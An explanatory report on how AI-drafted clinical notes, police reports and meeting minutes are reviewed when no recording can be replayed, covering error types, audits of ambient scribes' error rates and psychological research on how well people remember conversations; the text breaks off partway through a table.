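# Human review of AI-written accounts of events when no recording can be replayed

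## What is being reviewed, and what the reviewer has to check it against

AI systems now draft many records that people used to write themselves, such as clinical notes after medical visits, minutes of meetings and, in some police forces, reports of encounters on the street. The software writes the draft (the account) from a recording or transcript of the event (the source). Usually someone who took part in the event reads the account, corrects it and approves it, and other people then rely on it as the record. Reviewers often approve the account without opening the source, and sometimes the source no longer exists. Review is memory-only if the reviewer compares the account with what they remember, and source-backed if they compare it with the source. A similar problem arises in training AI models, when people judge a model's report of work they did not watch.

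Most of the research concerns medicine, where software called an ambient scribe listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. Perhaps three in ten American physicians used one around the start of 2026. Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) reported that 29% of physicians used voice-based documentation, including ambient scribes, up from 20% the previous spring. Those physicians were members of Doximity's own network and may not be typical. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported 28% for a wider category that covers AI help with billing codes, charts or visit notes.

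Elsewhere, survey estimates of scribe use vary widely. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 British general practitioners (GPs) used scribes in September and October 2025, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 British GPs, had found 14% about a month earlier. Neither sample was random. Australian estimates differ too. Wisbey (2025), in *GPs AI scribe use doubles in one year poll*, reported a poll figure of 40%, while The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* gives 18.7% and attributes the gap to different ideas of what counts as use. Physicians who have a scribe also don't always use it. In a randomized trial of two products, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, found that physicians used one in 33.5%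 of visits and the other in 29.5%.

### One visit, from speech to signature

In an invented but ordinary visit, a woman of 61 sees her doctor about her blood pressure and brings her daughter. The woman says she takes 5 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. Her daughter says it has been 10 mg since March, and the patient agrees. The patient mentions that she has twice felt dizzy on standing up. When the doctor asks about chest pain, the patient shakes her head. The daughter says that she herself gets migraines. The doctor takes the patient's blood pressure, does not listen to her chest, and asks her to come back in a month.

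*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how an AI scribe turns a clinical conversation into a note. The most important feature of this process for review is that each stage after the microphone works only on the output of the stage before it, so a loss at one stage usually carries through to the next.

The account begins with the microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop, which turns sound into an electrical signal. The device measures that signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. These leave out anything that made no sound, including a shaken head, the way the patient walked in, and any reasoning the doctor kept private. Background noise and overlapping voices degrade the sound that is captured. Some products then save a recording. Others process the signal as it arrives and may never save a recording to replay.

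Speech recognition then converts the signal into words. The software looks for a sequence of words that fits both the sound and the patterns in its training data. When mother and daughter talk at once, more than one sequence may fit, and the finished transcript does not normally show the alternatives. Tone and hesitation mostly disappear too, so a doubtful "ten, I think" and a firm "ten" can look much alike. Kuhn cites work on home-health visits in which speech recognition did worse for Black patients than for White patients, though that work tested only the recognition step, not a complete scribe.

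Next the software labels the speakers. It groups stretches of speech that seem to come from one voice and assigns each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. If it gets this wrong, it keeps the wording but attributes it to the wrong person. A daughter's migraines can end up in the patient's history, or a doctor's question can be recorded as a statement by the patient.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, then drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about format, building the text piece by piece by predicting likely continuations. The note is meant to be shorter than the visit, so the model leaves out most of the conversation. It also condenses and reorders what remains, and gives some matters more weight than others. It can keep an early statement but drop the later correction, which is the danger with the 5 mg and the 10 mg. It can also add material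 by completing a familiar clinical pattern, and the result reads smoothly whether or not it is right.

The doctor then reviews the draft and can restore some of the lost information. For example, a doctor who saw the patient shake her head can type "no chest pain". Kuhn advises doctors to "compare the draft with the encounter" at this step. But a doctor who does not open a recording or transcript can only compare the draft with their memory of the encounter, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

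By signing the draft, the doctor turns it into the record and takes responsibility for all of it. A later reader cannot tell from the signature which sentences the doctor wrote, which they checked, and which they only skimmed.

Finally, if a recording was made, it is deleted. The provider or the vendor keeps the audio for a set period, called the retention window, under rules that vary widely. After that, a reviewer looking into a dispute about the dose has to compare the note with somebody's recollection. Transcripts, drafts and technical logs may stay on a vendor's servers longer than the audio, as Kuhn points out, but they help only if the reviewer can open them.

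### Omission, fabrication and alteration

Suppose the draft for this visit has three things wrong with it.

- It leaves out the dizziness. This is an omission: the conversation established something and the account does not contain it.
- It includes the line "lungs clear on examination", although the doctor never listened to the patient's chest. This is a fabrication, since nothing of the kind occurred.
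- It gives the dose as 5 mg. This is an alteration: the conversation did cover the dose, but the account records it wrongly. The migraines would be an alteration too if the draft assigned them to the mother.

These definitions compare the account with the event, which is not always the same as comparing it with the source. If a patient shakes her head when asked about chest pain, a draft that says "patient denies chest pain" is correct, but the audio doesn't support it. Someone who scores notes against transcripts would mark that line as unsupported. If the speech recognition software misheard a dose, a note with the wrong dose will still match the transcript. Studies that count errors in AI-written notes have to choose whether to compare them with the event or the source, and their totals partly depend on that choice.

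The invented lung examination and the wrong dose are on the page, where the doctor might notice them. The dizziness was left out, so the doctor has to remember it without any prompt from the text. Kuhn suspects for this reason that omissions are harder to spot than plainly wrong insertions. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for how often reviewers catch either kind of error.

### Who reviews, and what they can open

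The doctor in the example took part in the event and can check the account against memory, but many later readers, such as a supervisor, a billing coder, the next doctor or a lawyer, were not there. Without a source, they can only check whether the account is plausible and consistent with itself. All three errors above would pass that test, because a blood-pressure patient on 5 mg of amlodipine with clear lungs and no dizziness is believable.

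A reviewer who took part in the event can check the account against memory, which covers some things a recording misses. A doctor, for example, knows what happened during the silent parts of a visit, which an audio file does not capture. How much a recording adds to memory therefore depends on the item being checked and the kind of source.

| Item to settle | Participant's memory only | Transcript | Audio or video |
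|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness missing from the note | Only if the doctor recalls it unprompted | Yes, if the software transcribed it | Yes, if audible |
| Lung examination that never took place | If the doctor remembers not doing it | Seldom, since examinations can be silent | Video, if the camera had a view; audio seldom |
| 5 mg in place of 10 mg | If the doctor remembers the correction | Yes, unless the software misheard the number | Yes, if audible |
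| The shaken head | If the doctor saw it and remembers | No | Video only |

A reviewer can search a transcript in seconds, but the language model wrote the draft from that same transcript. Comparing the two is a good way to catch errors the language model introduced, but a poor way to catch earlier speech recognition errors, such as misheard words and wrong speaker labels, because these can appear in both documents.

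### Police reports and meeting notes

Police reports now go through much the same steps with Draft One, a tool sold by Axon, a large maker of body cameras. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. The camera's audio uploads automatically, software transcribes it, and the officer can generate a narrative about five minutes after the recording stops. The draft cannot include anything nobody said aloud, so Axon advises officers to describe what they see while on the scene. Where the audio lacks something the report needs, the tool leaves a bracketed placeholder for the officer to fill in. Officers can also speak or type extra details before the software writes the draft, or skip the recording and supply only their own description. The system does not store these additions, so the source for those parts of the report disappears almost at once.

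Before submitting the report, the officer types his or her name under a statement. Axon's default wording, which agencies can change, has the officer affirm that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". This makes the officer's memory the standard, even though the software can show the recording and its transcript beside the draft. Officers need permission to play the recording, and by default a new user role can see the transcript but not the video or audio. An agency can also let officers generate drafts from any footage they have permission to open, including a colleague's. An officer who did that for an incident he or she had not attended would have no recollection of the events to check the draft against.

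Meeting notes go through the same steps, from microphone to transcript to summary, and contain the same kinds of errors, such as a dropped condition, a decision nobody made, or a task assigned to the wrong person. The main difference is that a meeting has several participants. If the organiser circulates the notes, the participants who read them can each check them against their own memory.

### How many errors survive review

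A little arithmetic ties these pieces together. Let e be the probability that a draft contains a particular error, such as a wrong dose. Let d be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of such errors that the reviewer corrects before approving the draft. The error then reaches the approved record with probability

e(1 − d).

If one draft in ten has a wrong dose and doctors catch 60% of those errors, four approved notes in a hundred will still have the wrong dose (0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04). These residual errors are the ones that matter to the next person who reads the record. The numbers here and below are illustrations, not findings.

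The share of notes in which clinicians notice an error is a different quantity, e × d, or six in a hundred. Researchers can easily lose this distinction when they ask users how accurate a scribe is. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of the 141 current users reported errors often or always, and the physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues noted clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". Both answers describe errors that somebody caught. If the doctors in the example grow careless and d falls from 60% to 30%, they will notice three wrong doses per hundred notes instead of six. The software will seem to have improved, even though the number of wrong doses they miss has risen from four to seven.

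A single overall catch rate is also inadequate, because d can differ from one kind of error to another. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of visible errors (fabrications and alterations) but only 20% of omissions. In a batch of drafts with 25 visible errors and 75 omissions, the reviewer corrects 20 of the former and 15 of the latter, and 60 of the 65 remaining errors are omissions. If the batch instead had 75 visible errors and 25 omissions, the same reviewer, reading just as carefully, would correct 65 errors, raising the overall catch rate from 35% to 65%. Anyone who had tested this reviewer only on planted fabrications would have expected 20 errors to remain in each batch, but 65 remain in the first and 35 in the second.

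Reviewers can catch one kind of error far more often than another. Police agencies can have Draft One insert absurd sentences into a draft, and the officer cannot submit the report until they are removed. One of Axon's examples mentions a spy ring of highly trained squirrels. The catch rate for these sentences in submitted reports is therefore always 100%. The feature may well make officers read the draft, but this rate doesn't show how often they would notice that the software had attributed a remark to the wrong person.

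The formula also assumes that review only removes errors, but a reviewer who misremembers can change a correct 10 mg to 5 mg. If f is the probability that the reviewer makes a correct passage wrong, the chance that the approved passage is wrong becomes e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f. There is no reason to assume that f is zero when the reviewer has only memory to check against. Since e is usually small, even a low f matters. In the example, an f of 2% would add almost two wrong doses per hundred notes to the four that slipped through.

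Ignoring f, the benefit of opening the source is e multiplied by the difference in catch rates between reviewers who have the source and reviewers who have only memory. If those rates were 90% and 60%, reviewing with the source would prevent three more wrong doses per hundred notes. To estimate the difference properly, researchers would have to give comparable reviewers the same drafts, with and without the source, and count the catches separately for each kind of error. They cannot estimate it from user surveys or from studies that count errors in unreviewed drafts, because those studies measure only e.

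## How AI accounts differ from the recorded event

Measuring how often drafts are wrong requires comparing them with the source before a reviewer corrects them. Several groups have done this for AI medical scribes, mostly with scripted or acted visits, which let them play the same conversation to several products without using real patients' recordings. Their results estimate e but not the catch rate, and because they come only from clinical notes, they shouldn't be applied to police reports or meeting minutes.

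### Tests with scripted and simulated visits

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident read the doctor's lines and a researcher read the patient's to one of two commercial AI scribes. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 drafts. The residents then checked the drafts for errors, and two researchers sorted the errors into types. The total was 127 errors, about three per draft, and 31 of the 44 drafts had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Irrelevant or misplaced text was more common with the second product, making up a quarter of its errors.

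Biro and colleagues don't report whether the residents had the script open while they searched the drafts. If they didn't, the exercise partly tested their memory, under easy conditions because they had just read the conversation aloud. In that case, the drafts probably contained more omissions than the 88 the residents found.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by grading each note against a list of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up for the case. They tested four commercial scribes and one free one by playing recordings of 14 simulated visits, about 13 minutes long on average, to a phone a foot away in a quiet room. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The free product raised the average because it missed or misstated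 46.1% of the facts, while the commercial products ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%.

About three errors per visit could have caused moderate or severe harm. In the worst case, the doctor on the recording ordered immediate hospital admission and a named antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. According to the free product's note, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

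Anderson and colleagues also checked the transcripts of the four commercial products. The average transcript had 13.9 errors that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of them reached it. The researchers suggest that the language model corrects for some recognition errors. Others were presumably in passages that the note would have left out anyway. Transcript errors therefore reach the note less often than one would expect from the software's design, and a reviewer may find mistakes in the transcript that aren't in the note.

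The products also differed in what they got wrong. All five recorded the same 35.8% of the facts correctly and all five failed on another 4.3%, so whether the remaining facts, about 60%, were recorded correctly depended on the product. A doctor who has learned which errors one scribe tends to make can't assume that another will make the same ones.

Ontario's government tested more products, though on only two recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the procedure. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, sent the same two simulated conversations to every company that wanted a place on its approved list, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. All 20 products that won approval had made at least one kind of error:

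- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine added things that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the finding "no masses found".
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These figures count products that made an error in at least one of two attempts, so they aren't error rates per note. The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are. The companies generated the notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, with no minimum, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%.

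The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the tests are now more than a year and a half old. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that Will Falk, a consultant, objected that better systems have appeared since. Participants in a discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also noted how fast the tools are changing. CP24 (2026) reports that the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, answered that doctors make the final decisions. That defence depends on doctors reading the notes carefully, and the Auditor General of Ontario found that the approved products didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had checked them. Canadian Healthcare Technology also reports that when the auditor general, Shelley Spence, saw her own doctor use a scribe, she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards.

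### An audit of 565 notes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed and most recent audit. The investigators ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, most of them in August 2026. Fifty-seven were recorded British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the investigators wrote the other 40. One product wrote two notes per consultation in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes. None of the products had access to a patient record.

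AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for one kind of error on each of the first 11 passes and for any other error on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and dropped those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then read the full note and transcript for each candidate, with instructions to refute it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes. Several passes often found the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

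The share of notes with a surviving error was 21.3% for one product and just over 40% for the other two. These figures can't fairly rank the products, because the first received transcripts while the others had to process audio.

Clinicians checked 33 of the 618 findings. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. False alarms therefore seem uncommon, but the sample is small, and the two clinicians accepted almost everything they saw as genuine, including all 13 rejected candidates that the investigators had mixed in. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They published their prompts and the transcript evidence for every finding, but the products' terms kept them from releasing the notes.

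### The errors a signer most needs to know about

Allergy and medication errors were the largest group in this audit, with about 47 distinct errors across 33 consultations. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. Each of these errors would look normal in a medication list.

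The same group contains omissions and fabrications. One note recorded a new prescription but left out the patient's answer about allergies. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later doctor might have withheld it needlessly. Anderson and colleagues found the opposite mistake in two of the five products they examined, which left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

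Invented identity details were the second-largest group of errors. One note described a man who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Many clinics connect the scribe to the patient's record, which should prevent most of these errors and some of the invented dates that Fox and colleagues found, such as "yesterday" turned into a particular day in August. Without both groups, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. This kind of error can still appear wherever the audio has a gap, because the products filled gaps with specific details that nobody had supplied. Axon's police-report tool leaves a placeholder instead.

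Two of the three products also included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The scribes had presented what patients said about themselves as the doctor's observations, which later readers will usually trust more. Fox and colleagues found this error in ten consultations but can't give a rate, because they don't know how many of the others took place by phone. A doctor who made the call can catch the error without a recording by reading the examination section, because they know they didn't examine the patient.

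In face-to-face visits, AI accounts can instead leave out examination findings. General practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a before-and-after study, often had to add findings by hand because they hadn't spoken them aloud in enough detail. A camera may help capture what nobody says. Fox and colleagues cite a simulation by Menz and colleagues in which scribes that used video as well as audio made almost none of the omissions that audio-only scribes made when recording patients' medicines.

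All three products sometimes recorded plans as completed actions. A heart tracing that the patient still had to book at reception was recorded as performed that day, and a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions. In a related case, a doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace. The note read "Thumb spica applied". This is the lost correction that Kuhn warns of. Two products made the mistake, but on the same consultation, so the case shows that such errors happen but not how often.

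One product regularly left out the diagnosis. For example, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but never named the illness. This happened in 22 consultations, all with the same product, which suggests that the cause is the way it formats notes. A doctor can check for this omission by making sure the note contains the diagnosis they gave.

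Fox and colleagues suspect that readers most easily miss the errors that read most smoothly, such as a precise but invented date. They didn't test this, because their study had no clinicians signing the accounts.

### Why published error rates disagree

Biro and colleagues found at least one error in 70% of drafts, and Fox and colleagues in 31%. Fox and colleagues searched more thoroughly, so their lower figure needs an explanation. Other audits use different units of measurement.

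| Audit | Notes | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Notes with at least one error | 70% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | Key facts missing or wrong | 26.3% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 40 | Products with a wrong drug in at least one note | 60% |
| Fox and colleagues, strict standard | 565 | Notes with at least one confirmed error | 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient standard | 115 | Notes with at least one confirmed error | 96.5% |

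The same product can look safe or dangerous depending on whether its error rate is given per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and colleagues, some of whom have ties to a vendor, in which 50 doctors reviewed almost 13,000 sentences of AI-written notes and marked 1.47% as hallucinated. If a note has 30 sentences and errors fall independently, the chance that it contains at least one hallucinated sentence is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%.

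The last two rows of the table differ mainly in how strict the reviewer was. Fox and colleagues took 115 of their notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same model judge every candidate under two instructions, using the same transcripts and settings. The strict instruction was to refute a candidate if this was at all defensible, and to reject paraphrase, justified clinical inference, normal documentation practice and immaterial details. The lenient instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model confirmed 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

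For example, the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of the candidate errors that involved text under the wrong heading, since a fact in the wrong place is still in the note, while the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. The choice of model also mattered, but less. Under the strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 alone found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes, and GPT-5.5 alone found them in 54.8%.

Neither standard gives the true rate, because there is no agreed definition of an error in a clinical note. The two clinicians accepted all 13 rejected candidates, which suggests that practising doctors' judgements are closer to the lenient standard. This evidence is weak, because people asked to confirm an error may be inclined to agree. But the audit misses any error that the first model never proposed, so 31.3% is more likely to be too low than too high for these notes.

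Vendors' own studies show the same sensitivity. In one by Vachhani and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, the flagged rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inference counted as supported. This matters for purchasing because NHS England tells health organisations to obtain a scribe's error rate from the supplier, but its guidance doesn't set a standard for measuring one. On the sampled notes, a supplier could truthfully have quoted either 28% or 97%.

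Published audits differ most in the share of errors that are omissions. That share was between 54% and 83% for the two products that Biro and colleagues tested, 76% for Anderson and colleagues, and 86% in an earlier study by Kernberg and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts. Fox and colleagues found 23.1%.

The strict standard explains much of the difference. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by finding the right number in the transcript. To confirm an omission, the reviewer must judge that the missing fact belonged in the note, and someone looking for grounds to refute the finding can nearly always argue that it didn't. The panel confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications it reviewed but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. At the higher rate, the search for omissions would have produced about 315 confirmed findings instead of 78, and omission would have been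 the largest category.

The panel also rejected a claimed omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. This was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections that the investigators re-examined. A doctor who doesn't find an allergy in the allergy section might well call it missing.

Some of the disagreement is probably real. Biro and colleagues used the same procedure for both of their products but got omission shares 29 percentage points apart. When Fox and colleagues count notes instead of errors, 15.4% contain an omission, close to the 18% that physicians reported for their own AI drafts in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues. The 23.1% figure is therefore no reason for reviewers to worry less about omissions.

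### How accurate clinicians' own notes are

Doctors' own notes also differ from what happened. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 primary-care visits at clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and compared the transcripts with the notes. The clinicians wrote the notes themselves, during the visit or within 24 hours. Only 15 of the 49 notes fully covered the medical issues that the patient had raised. For psychosocial matters, such as trouble affording food, 45 notes covered those the clinician had raised, but only 22 covered those the patient had raised. Nearly half of the notes also contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. Some of it may have been true, since a transcript doesn't show a silent examination, but Weiner and colleagues suspect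 that note templates with ready-made text were often the cause.

In an earlier study, actors posed as patients and secretly recorded 105 visits. The physicians' notes left out 455 findings and falsely documented 181, so omissions made up 72% of the errors. Omissions make up a similar share of errors in most audits of AI scribes.

Doctors' notes in hospitals also leave out more than they get wrong. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals, where a junior doctor usually writes the notes while a senior one talks. Clinicians identified 1,230 points in the discussions that were likely to affect a patient's progress or delay discharge if nobody wrote them down. The notes recorded 67.6% of these points correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and left out 28.3%. The errors included writing that a patient "denies nausea or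 vomiting" when she had said she still felt nauseous, and that a drain was to stay in when the surgeon wanted it removed. Individual junior doctors recorded between 35.5% and 88.9% of the important points correctly, a wider range than Anderson and colleagues found between the AI products they tested.

These junior doctors missed or got wrong 32.4% of points, compared with 26.3% for AI scribes, but the difference doesn't show that the software does better. The doctors worked on a busy ward, while the scribes were tested on clear recordings in a quiet room, and the two research teams chose their key facts in different ways.

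Doctors also record examinations that observers did not see them perform. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient encounters. The physicians believed the study was about how they carried out histories and examinations and how long these took. Their notes listed the body systems, such as the heart or the abdomen, that they said they had asked about or examined. Recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems they claimed to have asked about, and observers confirmed 53.2% of the examinations that an observer could have verified. Excluding a stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative raises the first figure to 54.2%.

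Most of the unsupported examinations had little to do with the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. American payment rules had long tied fees to what the note contained, and the software could fill in normal findings automatically. Doctors' notes therefore contained unsupported normal findings long before AI drafts included invented lines such as "lungs clear". A doctor used to seeing such lines in their own notes may not think to remove one.

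These studies looked only at human notes, but two others had people and AI write up the same recordings. Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary-care visits to 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit. For a heart-failure visit, the human notes scored 38.4 and the AI notes 32.8, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Some recordings deliberately included accented speech, background noise or masks, and The Hospitalist reports that the AI tools struggled most with the noise and the masks.

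The raters used an adapted version of a standard questionnaire about qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization. Such scores are only a rough guide to errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency-department notes in which two ratings of the same note on the original questionnaire hardly correlated (r = 0.07). *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six products on four simulated visits. The notes received good to excellent ratings, but no product was consistently free of errors.

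The second comparison found a much smaller gap between AI and human notes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 97 real visits and had an AI scribe and a specialist each write a note for every visit. Most of the team had worked for Suki, the company that makes the scribe. Reviewers with access to the audio and transcript gave the human notes an average of 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20. They marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the human ones, yet preferred the AI note more often (47% against 39%) and rated the AI notes as more thorough.

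In both comparisons the human writers worked from the recording and hadn't attended the visit, whereas a doctor ordinarily attends the visit and writes the note afterwards from memory and perhaps a few jottings. So neither study shows whether an AI draft is more accurate than the note the same doctor would have written unaided. If the draft is more accurate, at least for details such as doses and dates, then a doctor who corrects it from memory is sometimes relying on a less reliable source.

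## What participants remember of a conversation

A doctor who signs a draft without opening the recording can correct only what she remembers differently. Psychologists have studied memory for conversation since the 1970s, but mostly with students and other volunteers rather than doctors or police officers, so the recall rates they found are only a rough guide to what a reviewer would remember.

### How researchers measure recall

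Researchers record a conversation, wait, and then ask the participants to write down everything they can remember. They divide both the conversation and the recollections into idea units, each the smallest piece that carries some information or feeling, and look for matches. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who said that people on his floor had gone to a hockey team's pre-season game a couple of weeks earlier. The floor's outing, the game and the time count as three units. Only the gist has to match, so when another student remembered his own "Oh damn" as "Oh that's dope", the researchers counted it as recalled.

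Their experiment used 20 groups of three young adults. Two of the three talked for five minutes about music, television or living in Nashville while the third sat nearby playing computer chess, and then they swapped roles. The researchers didn't mention a memory test in advance. After a 20-minute video about astrophysics, each person had ten minutes to write down each conversation, which contained 221 idea units on average. Speakers recalled 30% of the ideas they had expressed, their conversation partners recalled 23% of those ideas, and the chess players recalled 12%. Participants in the conversations recalled between 7% and 44% of a conversation, and the chess players between less than 1% and 38%. Earlier studies had usually found recall of less than 20%, even after a few minutes.

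These figures count every idea equally, however trivial, so a doctor could remember everything of medical importance and still score 25%. The choice of unit also greatly affects the result, as it does when researchers count errors in notes. Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur (1999), in *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children*, asked 24 mothers to question their child about a play session that the mother hadn't seen. Three or four days later, the mothers recalled 5% of the utterances in the conversation, 35% of the details they had learned about the session, and 66% of the activities the child had told them about. The 35% figure is probably the closest measure of the kind of recall that a reviewer of a clinical note needs.

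### Why most of what people recall is right

People forget most of a conversation, but what they report is usually correct. In the experiment by Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, about 15% of what participants wrote down was comments and inferences. Of the remaining ideas, 95% matched something in the recording. Diamond and colleagues (2020) found much the same for real-world events in *The Truth Is Out There*. Younger and older adults went through experiences that the researchers could verify, and described them days to years later. They remembered less as time passed, but 93% to 95% of the details they gave were accurate. Memory scientists and other academics surveyed had expected far more errors.

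A doctor's corrections may be less accurate than the 95% found for free recall. People who recall freely can leave out whatever they're unsure about, which keeps their accuracy high. A reviewer has to judge every line of the draft, including lines about matters she would never have brought up herself. When the mothers recalled freely, 88% of their statements were right in gist, but they did much worse when Bruck and colleagues gave them a text to check.

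### What people forget first

People usually forget the exact wording of a sentence within seconds. In a 1967 experiment by Sachs, which Bruck and colleagues summarise, people heard a sentence and soon couldn't tell it from a paraphrase, though they rarely mistook a sentence with a different meaning for the original. Later studies found that people remember the wording of jokes, insults and figures of speech better. A police officer can therefore often confirm the substance of what a witness said, but seldom the exact words quoted.

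People also forget what prompted a piece of information. During the play session, a man had walked in looking for his fire hat. Twelve mothers learned about him only after a researcher had told them to ask about a surprise and shown the child the hat. Six of the twelve mentioned the man when they later recalled the conversation, and only two of those six mentioned the prompting. Leaving out the prompting could also matter in a clinical note or police report, where a symptom or admission that someone volunteered may carry more weight than one they agreed to when asked.

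Participants usually remember their own remarks better than other people's. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues found this advantage after 20 minutes, and they cite Ross and Sicoly, who found it after three or four days (5.6% for people's own remarks, 2.6% for others'). Some studies found no advantage, or a slight one for the listener. If the advantage holds for doctors, they will remember their advice better than the patient's story, which, unlike the advice, they can't reconstruct from their own habits. The doctors that Weiner and colleagues filmed covered social problems less often in their notes when the patient, rather than the doctor, had raised them, though the doctors may have thought those problems less important rather than forgotten them.

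In *Linguistic features of spontaneous speech predict conversational recall*, Diachek and Brown-Schmidt (2024) studied 59 pairs and found that people were more likely to remember remarks that contained an "um" or "uh", or that went with an "okay" or "yeah". Disagreement had no measurable effect. In the three-person experiment, people also remembered ideas from early in a conversation better than later ones. That could be a problem in medicine, where patients sometimes raise their main worry as they are leaving.

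Delay reduces how much people recall far more than it reduces their accuracy. In one study that Bruck and colleagues cite, participants recalled about 10% of a conversation immediately afterwards and 4% a month later. A doctor who signs her notes in the evening is therefore likely to miss more errors than one who signs between patients, but she won't necessarily introduce more. These experiments don't show what happens when someone has fifteen similar conversations in a day. A doctor might confuse patients who have the same complaint and "correct" one patient's note with another patient's dose.

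### Checking a text from memory

People usually find it easier to judge whether a statement is right (recognition) than to produce the information themselves (free recall). Bruck and colleagues describe an example from Kintsch and Bates, who tested students on a lecture. Five days later, the students could still tell sentences from the lecture apart from paraphrases, but students who had to write down everything they remembered managed only three or four sentences on average.

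Reviewing an account involves a good deal of recognition, and the second part of the study by Bruck and colleagues comes close to review from memory alone. The researchers gave each mother 20 typed passages from her own conversation, averaging about 52 words. They left five passages exact and changed the meaning of another five, for example by adding the child's report of a Santa Claus film that the child had never mentioned. In the other ten, they kept the meaning but changed who said something, how the mother had got the information or, in a few cases, a memorable word. They told the mothers that some passages contained mistakes or deliberate changes, and asked them to mark anything missing, added or altered.

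| What the researchers did to the passage | Mothers said something was wrong | Mothers corrected it accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Left it exact | 27% | – |
| Changed the meaning | 64% | 48% |
| Gave words to the wrong speaker | 39% | 31% |
| Made prompted answers look spontaneous, or the reverse | 31% | 23% |

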